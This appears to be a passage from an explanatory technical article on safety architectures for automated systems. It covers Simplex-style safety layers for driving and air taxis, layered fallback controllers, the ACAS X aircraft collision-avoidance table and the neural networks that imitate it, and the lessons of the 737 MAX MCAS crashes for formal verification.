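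A long gap gives other drivers room to cut in, and after each cut-in the car has to slow down to restore the distance. Hasuo accepts that the required responses can be "quite harsh" on comfort and fuel consumption. He leaves the parameter values to traffic laws, regional customs and the vehicle's specifications. His quoted example (ρ = 0.3, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8) gives a gap of 70 metres at 30 metres per second, or about 1,440 vehicles an hour. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) mentions separate research on choosing values that balance safety and progress. The proof holds for any values that satisfy its assumptions, so it cannot determine which to choose.

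### Measuring the brakes instead of assuming the worst

The assumed braking ability sacrifices a lot of functionality, and one way to recover some of it is to measure braking ability during operation. The air taxi's controller predicts how the vehicle's speed should change and compares the prediction with the actual change. It attributes any difference to wind, extra weight or lost thrust, and calculates how hard the vehicle could still slow down. The safety layer keeps a list of recent estimates and uses the lowest one. A sudden loss of thrust therefore lowers the speed limit at once, while an improvement raises it only after the lower estimates have dropped off the list.

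In a simulated landing from 100 metres with no obstacles, this reduced the landing time by 34.2%. Bansal and colleagues saw no collisions in any of their landing simulations. However, they did not include a neural network for perception in the simulations, so they treated every obstacle the safety layer found as one that a network had missed.

The faster landing comes with a weaker guarantee. Suppose the air taxi is certain to detect obstacles 20 metres away. If it can decelerate at 4.69 m/s², and we ignore computing delays, it may descend at 13.7 m/s. If its deceleration suddenly falls to 1.34 m/s², it needs 70 metres to stop and takes almost five seconds to slow to its new speed limit of 7.3 m/s. It could hit an obstacle during that time. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but argue that a collision would require several unlikely things to happen together. They also doubt that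 anyone can determine the true worst case, since engines wear out and parts fail in many ways.

The same method would be harder to use in a car. An air taxi uses its thrust throughout the descent, so its controller constantly receives evidence about that thrust. A car on a motorway may not brake for many minutes, and it cannot directly measure the brakes of the car in front.

### Sharing information between the network and the safety layer

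In Perception Simplex, the safety layer can override the network but cannot help it find a better plan. Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues published in May 2026, also sends verified constraints, such as the position of a missed obstacle, to the learned planner, and sends selected outputs of the network to the safety layer.

The link to the planner gives it a second chance before the safety layer intervenes:

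1. The planner proposes an action, and the safety layer checks it.
2. If the action violates a constraint, the safety layer sends the constraint back and requests a new action.
3. If the new action passes the check, the car carries it out.
4. If it fails, the safety layer applies its own safe action, such as braking.

As in other Simplex designs, the proof relies on a sound check and on a safe action that is always available. The proof does not account for the time replanning takes. At 17.7 metres per second, a car travels 1.8 metres every tenth of a second, so the safety layer must request replanning before the car reaches the last point from which it can still stop.

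In the other direction, the network sends the safety layer the lane boundaries it has detected. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles farther to the side.

Bansal and colleagues analyse when the safety layer may use such information. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane-detection error makes the car's plan unsafe, and f₂ the probability that an obstacle-detection error does. Let f₃ be the probability that a lane-detection error misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe plan is then:

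| What has failed | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

Their theorem on independent functions follows from the top row. If lane detection works correctly and is independent of obstacle detection, the new design gives the same protection against a missed obstacle as Perception Simplex.

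Another theorem compares the risks when both functions fail. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the probability of an unsafe plan is 92% for the network alone, 20% for Perception Simplex and 56% for Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal, but the increase from 20% to 56% in this example is large, so their description can be true only if the two functions rarely fail together.

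They also prove that the safety layer must not use upstream functions, such as cleaning sensor data, whose results feed the network's obstacle detection. They exclude downstream functions, which use the detector's results, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

### What the simulations recovered

Bansal and colleagues used TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network, for the tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present, so that the car behaved as if the network had missed the obstacle. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

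| Design | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in own lane: routes completed | Obstacle in nearby lane: routes completed | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in a nearby lane, no design had a collision, and adding lane information recovered six of the nine routes that Perception Simplex had lost, bringing the total completed to seven of ten. If lane information made no difference, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The size of the improvement is less certain, because seven successes in ten are consistent with a true completion rate from about 35% to 93%.

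The completed routes still took 44% longer than with the network alone. Bansal and colleagues attribute this delay to releasing the throttle, but the safe speed limit itself probably causes much of it. The network alone had driven faster than that limit, and Perception Simplex, which brakes instead of releasing the throttle, took about as long in its one completed run. Lane information cannot remove the part of the delay that the limit causes.

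When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safety designs avoided every collision but completed no route, partly because each run ended as soon as the car stopped. A real car might still find a way around the obstacle.

TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested the link to the planner separately, in the nuPlan simulator. With an obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs, because the planner had begun to change lanes before the safety layer needed to brake. They compare this with the failures in CARLA, a different simulator, where the car also used a different planner. They did not repeat the 39 runs with the link switched off, so it is unclear how many of the successes the link caused. Nobody has yet tested both links in one car.

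### Whether one network can supply independent information

Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent if neither feeds into the other, so lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent even if both use the results of the same earlier step. In TransFuser++, both start from the same camera images and laser scans. End-to-end networks also commonly compute several outputs from shared internal layers. A fault in a shared layer could cause the network to misplace a lane boundary and miss an obstacle at the same time.

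Under the theorem on upstream functions, the safety layer cannot use a shared step directly. But if it uses lane boundaries that come from that step, an error in the step can still reach it indirectly. The theorem on independent functions avoids this problem by covering only cases in which the lane boundaries are correct.

Engineers therefore cannot multiply the two failure rates, just as they cannot for a network and its supervisor. If each function fails in 1 of 1,000 situations and a shared layer causes half of each one's failures, they fail together in about 1 of 2,000 situations.

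Bansal and colleagues respond that using the lane output adds no new failure modes, because a car needs correct lane boundaries anyway, just as it needs working brakes. With wrong boundaries, it could drift into oncoming traffic whatever its safety layer did. But their own formulas suggest that there is a new failure mode. If the network misses an obstacle straight ahead and also misplaces the lane boundary, Perception Simplex still brakes, but Synergistic Simplex may place the obstacle in the next lane and only release the throttle.

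The experiments do not test this case, because they assume correct lane detection and contain no deliberate lane errors. But the new design sometimes braked because the lane detector placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane. The detected boundaries may have been slightly wrong even in these simple scenes. The car stopped unnecessarily here, but an error in the other direction could cause a crash.

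Designers could reduce the dependence on the lane detector by getting lane positions from a map and a separate positioning system. They could also make the safety layer brake for anything directly in the car's path, regardless of the detector's output. That would bring back some of the unneeded stops, mainly on bends, where the road curves away from an obstacle straight ahead.

### Using several baseline controllers

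The designs discussed so far recover functionality by giving the safety layer better information. Jäger and colleagues instead enlarge the recoverable region, so the advanced controller can stay in control longer.

Part of the gain comes from taking the bend in the path ahead into account. The robot must stay within 1 metre of its path, and whether it can recover from a given position depends on how sharply the path bends and in which direction. A region that is valid for every bend is small because it contains only the states from which the robot can recover on all of them. The decision module therefore estimates the bend ahead and considers only the regions for similar bends.

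This makes safety depend on the estimate. If the module fits a curve to many points of the path, it can underestimate a sharp bend and let the advanced controller continue too long. If it uses only a few points, noise can trigger unnecessary takeovers. Jäger and colleagues used few points in their idealised simulation and more points on the real robot.

They also compared 24 settings of a standard path-following controller and kept the best slow one and the best fast one as baseline controllers. The slow one can recover from more states, while the fast one usually recovers sooner. The advanced controller may continue as long as at least one baseline controller could still rescue the robot. To test this, they reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds in 1,000 simulated runs per arrangement.

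| Baseline controllers | Mean distance from path at takeover | Largest distance at takeover | Mean recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only (1 m/s) | 0.406 m | 0.601 m | 2.8 s |
| Fast only (1.5 m/s) | 0.392 m | 0.656 m | 2.3 s |
| Both | 0.439 m | 0.706 m | 2.5 s |

With both controllers, the takeover happened 12% farther from the path than with the fast one alone. The comparison with the slow controller is less direct because the robot also drove more slowly in those runs. The robot stayed within its 1-metre limit in every arrangement.

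The real robot needed a larger safety margin than the simulated one. In the idealised simulation, the decision module had to predict only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. This was far too short for the real robot, which in one test ended up 11.4 metres from its path. The mathematical model had left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond.

When the module predicted half a second ahead, each baseline controller alone kept the robot within 0.94 metres. With both controllers, the robot exceeded the limit by up to 11 centimetres in 3 of 43 interventions, all when the fast controller took over directly. Predicting three-quarters of a second ahead kept the robot within 0.69 metres in every arrangement, but also made the baseline controllers intervene earlier. This extra margin may well have taken away more room than the second controller added, which was less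 than 5 centimetres in simulation. Jäger and colleagues chose the prediction time by experiment, so the proof does not fully cover the real robot.

The loss of functionality can still be small if the advanced controller is good. In three runs on an urban test track, the advanced controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human operator. Away from the start and end of the route, the baseline controllers intervened three times in total, for at most about a second each. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path.

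### Falling back in layers

A baseline controller can keep a car safe without getting it to its destination. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) describes a car that must cross two lanes of traffic and stop at a set point on the hard shoulder. If its safety rule covers only the distance to the car in front, it may be unable to leave its original lane.

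With an extension called goal-aware RSS, engineers can also prove that the car reaches its goal. They divide the manoeuvre into steps: adjust the speed to fit a gap in the traffic, change lanes twice, and stop. They then work backwards. To stop at the target from 20 m/s while braking at 4 m/s², the car must complete the second lane change, onto the shoulder, at least 50 metres before the target. This requirement determines when the earlier steps have to happen.

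The proof assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed. Eberhart and colleagues therefore add ordinary RSS as a fallback. If another car changes speed, the automated car gives up its goal and only avoids collisions.

The combination has two proven guarantees. If the other cars keep their speed, the car reaches the target without a collision. If they change speed, the car may miss the target but still avoids hitting anyone, provided nobody drives into it from behind. The second guarantee requires the goal-aware layer to always keep the car in the recoverable region of the layer below.

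Eberhart and colleagues also address the return to the more capable controller. Control could switch back and forth forever, with the car staying safe but never finishing its manoeuvre, so they limit the number of switches. Another version sets a minimum time for each fallback and, after a deadline, leaves the simpler controller in charge.

The implementation reportedly stayed safe and reached the goal when this was possible. In real traffic, the stronger guarantee may seldom apply for long, because it requires the other cars to have exactly zero acceleration, and few drivers hold their speed that steadily while someone merges in front of them. To make it apply more often, designers would have to prove the goal-aware rule for a range of accelerations, which would probably require larger gaps between the cars.

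## Aircraft collision avoidance: a probabilistic design flown as a fixed table

An aircraft's collision avoidance system has to recommend a manoeuvre without knowing what the other aircraft will do. For decades, engineers handled this uncertainty with hand-written rules. The designers of the newest system for airliners instead describe it with probabilities, and a computer on the ground works out the best advice for every situation in advance. The aircraft carries the result as a fixed table.

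### The hand-written rules of TCAS II

Most airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, puts the number of equipped aircraft at 25,000 or more in its *ACAS Guide* (2025). TCAS II is a last resort if air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

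Its rules measure danger in time instead of distance, an idea that the American scientist John Morrel proposed in 1956. The time to closest approach is roughly

τ = distance between the aircraft / speed at which they are closing

A light aircraft 2 nautical miles away and closing at 200 knots has a τ of 36 seconds, and so does a jet 6 nautical miles away and closing at 600 knots. When τ falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, TCAS II checks whether the aircraft will also be close in height. If so, it selects a resolution advisory by projecting a climb and a descent, picking the direction that leaves more vertical room, and choosing the gentlest instruction that leaves enough.

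Each rule is easy to understand, but engineers had to add more as they found exceptions. Two aircraft 0.3 miles apart and closing at 10 knots have a τ of 108 seconds, but a slight turn could make them collide much sooner, so TCAS II also uses a minimum distance. Problems in service led to other changes. Pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" sometimes increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it, so version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". Version 7.1 also monitors whether pilots comply, because investigators found after the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen in Germany that the previous version often failed to reverse its advice in time when the other aircraft's movements made that advice ineffective.

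TCAS II is deterministic and rule-based, but it is no longer simple. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) says that TCAS II has substantially reduced the risk of collisions, but that its logic is difficult to modify and poorly suited to new sources of tracking data.

### Calculating the advice in advance

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, began developing ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) to replace TCAS II. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) identifies noisy sensors and variation in how pilots and aircraft behave as the two main uncertainties the system must handle.

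The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a list of states and actions, with a cost for each action and a probability for each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action taken. A computer then finds the cheapest action in every state by dynamic programming, which means starting at the end of the encounter and working backwards. The expected cost of action a in state s with t steps left is

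Q(t, s, a) = cost of a + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(t − 1, s′)

where the sum covers every possible next state s′, and V is the cost of the best action in that state.

A small example shows the calculation. An aircraft is level with an intruder or above it, and we measure their vertical separation in bands. If both are in the same band when they pass, the penalty is 100. At each step the system can stay silent, which has no penalty, or advise a climb, which has a penalty of 5 because it disturbs the flight. If it stays silent, the separation has a 60% chance of staying the same, a 20% chance of growing by one band and a 20% chance of shrinking by one. If the two aircraft are in the same band, it can only grow, with a 40% chance. If the system advises a climb, the separation has an 80% chance of growing by one band and otherwise stays the same.

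With one step left and the aircraft one band apart, silence costs 20% × 100 = 20 and a climb costs 5. With two steps left, silence costs 0.2 × 25 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because 25, 5 and 0 are the best costs one step later. A climb costs 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. The full table is:

| Bands apart | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silent 10.8, climb 12.6 | Silent 17, climb 14 | Silent 60, climb 25 |
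| 1 | Silent 6.6, climb 7 | Silent 8, climb 6 | Silent 20, climb 5 |
| 2 | Silent 1.8, climb 5.2 | Silent 1, climb 5 | Silent 0, climb 5 |

With three steps left, giving no alert has the lowest expected penalty even if the aircraft are at the same height, because they may drift apart and there is still time to climb later. This waiting follows from the probabilities and penalties rather than from a rule someone wrote.

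The penalty for an alert therefore affects safety. If the designers set it at 12 instead of 5, the system would not issue an alert until the last step. For aircraft one band apart with two steps left, the expected number of alerts would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, but the probability of a collision would rise from zero to 4%.

In flight, the system does not know the exact state, so it estimates the probability of each possible state and weights the costs in the table by those probabilities. Suppose there are two steps left, and the aircraft have a 70% probability of being one band apart and a 30% probability of being two bands apart. Silence then has an average cost of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 and a climb has an average cost of 5.7, so the system advises a climb. If the probabilities were 60% and 40%, silence would have the lower average cost.

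The design therefore uses probability twice, in the encounter model on the ground and in the state estimate in the air. The table itself is fixed, so engineers can read any entry and repeat the calculation behind it, and the same estimate always produces the same advice. The real table is far larger than this one. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes two linked parts, with about 700,000 and 38 million points. The system interpolates between these points, then adjusts the costs for factors the table leaves out, such as nearby ground or another aircraft's advisories.

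### Fewer alerts and fewer near collisions

ACAS Xa is the version for airliners. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares it with TCAS II in the most detail. Its team recorded more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and built a statistical model that generates similar encounters. They simulated both systems in encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. To compare alerts, they also replayed real encounters from the radar data.

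In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The simulated traffic would have had 3,835 of these without an avoidance system. The table's figures for how many remain with each system are calculated from the published rates of about 4.9% for TCAS II and 3.7% to 4.2% for ACAS Xa.

| Measure | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
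| Near mid-air collisions remaining, out of 3,835 | About 188 | About 142 to 161 |
| Resolution advisories in the radar encounters | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close radar encounters without a corrective advisory, out of 86 | 2 | 13 |

ACAS Xa performs best when the other aircraft broadcasts its own position. If both aircraft are equipped and one pilot ignores an advisory, ACAS Xa reduces the remaining risk by up to 47% compared with TCAS II. It also issues 86% fewer advisories when an aircraft levels off 1,000 feet above or below another, the main cause of unwanted alerts in Europe.

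ACAS Xa was less safe between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had an avoidance system. EUROCONTROL traced this to encounters in which one aircraft climbs or descends after another and ACAS Xa tells a pilot to level off after crossing the other's altitude. That instruction sometimes caused a near collision. Both systems prevent nearly all near collisions between equipped aircraft, so the added risk is much smaller than the overall benefit.

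The 13 very close encounters without a corrective advisory meant that the system missed a European target of issuing one in at least 95% of cases. Expert groups from both sides of the Atlantic accepted this in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower overall collision risk. The alert cost in the small table sets the same kind of trade-off. A hand-written rule could have guaranteed an alert whenever two aircraft came that close, but pilots would have heard many more unnecessary alerts.

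These simulations use a standard model of how pilots respond and include no wind. They are good evidence for the overall reduction in risk because they test both systems on the same encounters. They are less informative about future traffic, so EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS Xa in service.

### Approved, but not yet widespread

*Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added ACAS X to the international standards of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, effective November 2022. An EU regulation (2025) requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, and ACAS Xa has been allowed in European airspace since March 2025.

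According to an undated FAA presentation, the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. The presentation lists no certifications granted for ACAS Xa. A bill before the U.S. Congress would require the FAA to produce a roadmap for widespread adoption, so the table still seems to be rare in airline service.

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also recommend turns. Its standard dates from December 2020, but EUROCONTROL reported in April 2025 that it was not approved for operations in Europe. Unmanned Airspace reports that in February 2026 the FAA issued radar standards that include a class designed to support ACAS Xu. The table is only part of the system, whose algorithm description in EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020) is 764 pages long.

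### Neural networks that imitate the table

Adding turns makes the table larger because it has to cover more combinations of positions, directions and speeds. Pagetti (2023) gives its size as about 4 gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains that the table was too large for the avionics of the time and describes training neural networks to imitate it.

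The networks take the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. They return a score for each of five options: no alert, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The researchers split the table into parts and trained a small network on each, which kept the running time close to that of a table lookup. The networks had to approximate the table's scores while keeping the same option lowest, because a tiny error can change the advice when two options have nearly equal scores. In simulation, the networks performed as well as the table.

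Pagetti reports 45 networks totaling 3 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the table's size. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 have about 585,000, which take up 2.3 megabytes at four bytes each, consistent with the reported total.

Engineers could inspect the table entry by entry, but they cannot do this with the networks. Katz and colleagues addressed the problem in *Reluplex* (2017), which presents a tool for proving properties of networks and tests it on these ones. Most neurons in such a network pass on their input if it is positive and return zero otherwise:

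output = max(0, input)

The tool writes the network as a set of equations of this kind and adds linear inequalities that describe a violation of the property. An input that satisfies all of them is a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds for every permitted input.

Each neuron has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, fixes these inconsistencies one by one, and considers the two cases separately only if a neuron repeatedly needs fixing.

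Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and others on only one. They proved for 42 networks that "no alert" is never the preferred option when an intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. They found that 35 of the 36 networks tested violated another property, which required that "no alert" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. They also found a counterexample to a rule about which advice may follow a weak left turn. Some checks ran out of time. The refuted properties mostly concern needless turns, so the refutations do not show that the networks would cause collisions.

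Reluplex was a breakthrough in 2017 but is now mainly of historical interest. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes Marabou, a successor that searches more efficiently, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, common in image recognition. Even proving all ten properties would not show that the networks always give the same advice as the table, because the properties cover only some situations.

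### Keeping part of the table as a fallback

Damour and colleagues (2021) propose a hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Their design does not require the networks to be right everywhere:

1. Engineers divide the possible inputs into small regions.
2. For each region, a verification tool tries to prove that the network's advice agrees with the table's.
3. If it succeeds, the aircraft uses the network in that region.
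4. If it fails, the aircraft keeps that part of the table and uses it instead.

This resembles runtime assurance, but the engineers decide before the flight which component to trust. In flight, the system only has to look up which region the aircraft is in. A failed proof increases memory use but doesn't reduce safety, so the verification tool can leave difficult regions unproven.

The 3 megabytes cover only the networks. If engineers have to keep a fraction f of the table, the hybrid needs about 3 + 4,000f megabytes, plus a record of which regions use the networks. The formula gives 43 megabytes for 1% of the table and 403 for 10%. The saving therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the table engineers can prove the networks reproduce.

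The hardest regions to verify are probably those where the best advice changes. If the table recommends a weak left turn at one corner of a region and no alert at another, the network may switch between them at a slightly different place than the table does. Engineers could accept either answer throughout the region, which would make the proof easier, but they would then have to show that both are safe there.

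*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* turns this kind of reasoning into a structured safety argument for the aviation standard on learned components, which is still in development. The argument uses the table as its reference, but a network that matches the table perfectly also reproduces any mistakes in it.

### Checking the table against a proof

Jeannin and colleagues looked for such mistakes in a 2015 version of the airliner table. They could not simulate every possible future from every table entry, so they first worked out safe regions, which are the positions and speeds from which a given advisory prevents a near collision if the pilot follows it.

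For the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, the model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until reaching that rate. At a quarter of gravity, an aircraft in level flight reaches the rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If an intruder approaches head-on at the same height, with a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, the aircraft must be at least 5.6 × 1,000 + 500 = 6,100 feet apart, or about one nautical mile, for the advisory to be safe.

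The required distance grows quickly if the pilot responds late. The model allows for the worst case during the delay, in which the pilot accelerates downwards at a third of gravity. With a delay of 3 seconds, the aircraft needs about 17 seconds to get 100 feet above its original height, so the advisory has to come when the intruder is still almost three miles away.

Jeannin and colleagues proved with the theorem prover KeYmaera that no near collision can happen if every advisory comes from inside its safe region. They left the speeds, accelerations and distances as symbols, so the same proof works for later versions of the table. Checking an entry then takes only some arithmetic. They checked every combination of the table's grid values:

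187 × 37 × 101 × 25 × 25 × 45 × 33 = 648,591,384,375

With a 3-second delay, 97.7% of these points were either safe or had no safe alternative. The share proved safe is smaller, because the 97.7% includes points where no available advisory could guarantee separation. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory was outside its safe region, although a different advisory would have been inside.

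In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet above it, which is descending at the same rate. The two would pass each other's altitude well before they met. But the table's advice is "Do not climb", and if the pilot levels off, the intruder descends to almost the same height and passes with only 67 feet of vertical separation about 22 seconds later. The team traced this mainly to poor estimates of the time until the aircraft met, and the designers began improving those estimates.

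In another, the aircraft are 150 feet apart horizontally, with the intruder 1,000 feet above and descending. The table gives no alert. If the pilot climbs for one second before the next advisory, even the strongest available descent comes too late.

Many of the 15 billion points are probably not real dangers, because the model assumes that pilots follow the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a second later. The safe regions may also be too cautious when there is no alert. The comparison is more useful for finding situations for engineers to examine than for measuring how often the system fails.

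Jeannin and colleagues suggest several ways to use the safe regions in the design itself. Engineers could give unsafe advisories a prohibitive penalty, either when calculating the table or during flight. They could also use a safety filter to check the final advisory and replace it if it is outside its safe region. The filter gives the strongest guarantee, but it adds a component to the aircraft.

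### What can go wrong between and beyond the entries

ACAS X interpolates costs between the grid points of its table, so checking every grid point does not cover the situations between them. Suppose that at one point climbing has a cost of 0, descending 10 and levelling off 4, while at the next point climbing has a cost of 10, descending 0 and levelling off 4. Halfway between, climbing and descending both have a cost of 5, so the system would choose levelling off, which is not the best choice at either point. Engineers therefore have to analyse the inside of each grid cell as well as its corners. The table of braking decisions avoided this problem by rounding every reading to the cautious side.

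The proof also assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line without an avoidance system of its own. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) relaxes the assumption about the intruder by treating the encounter as a game against an intruder that may manoeuvre. It proves conditions under which the aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. To apply this result to the table, engineers would still have to show that the table's advice leads to one of those manoeuvres.

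Safety also depends on whether pilots follow the table's advice. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that earlier versions of the logic assumed every pilot would respond to every alert in the same way, and that flights can be less safe when pilots respond differently. They extended the method to allow for varied responses. According to FAA figures quoted by The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend. In the small table, lowering compliance from 80% to 65% would raise the chance of a collision from 20% to 35% for aircraft at the same height with one step left.

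The calculation omits aircraft whose transponders, the radios that answer other aircraft's signals, are not working. In September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both carried TCAS II, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so neither system could warn its pilots. ACAS Xa addresses this failure by adding an alert for a transponder that unexpectedly goes into standby.

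Designers also switch off some alerts below set altitudes near the ground. Below those limits, pilots get no advice to manoeuvre, however carefully engineers have checked the table. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a US bill that would make the FAA study whether ACAS Xa could give alerts at lower altitudes.

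## When the verified algorithm is not the safer choice

In simulation, ACAS Xa left fewer near collisions than the hand-written rules it replaces, so a more capable design made flying safer. Designers who give up capability for a proof expect the opposite. Their reasoning needs several premises:

1. The simple algorithm meets its specification.
2. The specification rules out the hazard.
3. The assumptions behind the proof hold in use.
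4. Giving up the other functions creates no new hazard.
5. The more capable algorithm would cause more harm overall.
6. The simple algorithm is therefore safer.

A proof establishes only the first of these, and any of the other premises can be false.

### A simple rule that relied on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that followed a short, deterministic rule. If a sensor reported a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Reuters.

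The FAA's review of the aircraft (2020) identified three flaws in this logic. MCAS read only one angle-of-attack sensor, so one bad reading could activate it. It reset whenever the pilot released the electric trim switch, and if the reading was still high, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command also moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator alone.

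All three flaws appear in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian report on the first crash, Lion Air Flight 610. The left and right sensors differed by about 21 degrees because a repair shop had miscalibrated the left one. Soon after the first officer took control, MCAS ran for eight seconds and moved the trim setting from 5.4 units to 3.4, where a lower number means more nose-down. He raised it only to 3.6. A second round like that would leave it at 1.8. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* counts 24 rounds before the pilots lost control.

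The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew switched off the electric stabilizer trim, adjusted it by hand and landed safely. The design therefore depended on pilots diagnosing the problem while several other warnings were active.

Boeing had certified MCAS without formally proving it correct, but a proof would not have helped if the specification was "when the sensor reports a high angle, lower the nose", because the software did exactly that. Checking the design against a requirement for the whole aircraft, such as "no single failed sensor may prevent the pilots from controlling pitch", would have produced a counterexample. Boeing's later changes come close to meeting that requirement. MCAS now uses both sensors, acts once per high-angle event, and stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft.

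Formal verification might have helped with another fault, since a systematic check of the software against the certified design should have found it. The design called for a message on every aircraft warning when the two sensors disagreed, but the installed software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT found that the missing message contributed to the maintenance engineer's failure to fix the sensor problem before the crash.

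### Do accidents mostly come from bad requirements?

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, argues in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She writes that of the hundreds she had examined over 40 years, none came from a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. She adds that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, and that nobody has a complete discrete mathematical model of a complex physical system. A later column in the same magazine quotes Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, who conceded in 1996 that the world did not suffer much from the problem his field had set out to solve.

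Leveson's record is strong evidence that requirements deserve more attention, but it doesn't measure how much verification contributes. Developers of critical software already work hard to remove coding errors, so the remaining accidents will mostly have other causes. The word "complete" also makes her claim hard to refute, because after almost any accident an investigator can think of a requirement that would have ruled it out. Her point about discrete models applies less to proofs like the one for the stopping vehicle, which models continuous motion, though that proof still assumes a minimum braking force.

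Her criticism also applies to the alternatives. She writes that testing shows only whether software is consistent with its requirements, and that simulation covers only situations the engineers thought of. A neural network trained and tested against the wrong goal has the same problem as a program proved to meet that goal.

Experts disagree about whether writing requirements in a formal language helps to find the flaws. The later column argues that it can hide them, because specialists in other fields find formal languages hard to review. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), on software security, argues that it is useful to have to state early which parts of a system trust which others. If an engineer had had to write "the angle-of-attack reading is correct" as an assumption of MCAS, reviewers could at least have challenged it. But *After Cheap Discovery* warns that when a proof fails shortly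 before a release, an organisation may weaken the specification until the proof passes. It recommends reviewing specification changes as carefully as code changes.

### Where verified software still fails

A distributed system runs on several machines that have to keep their data consistent even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the assumptions behind proofs of such systems hold on real computers. They found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs.

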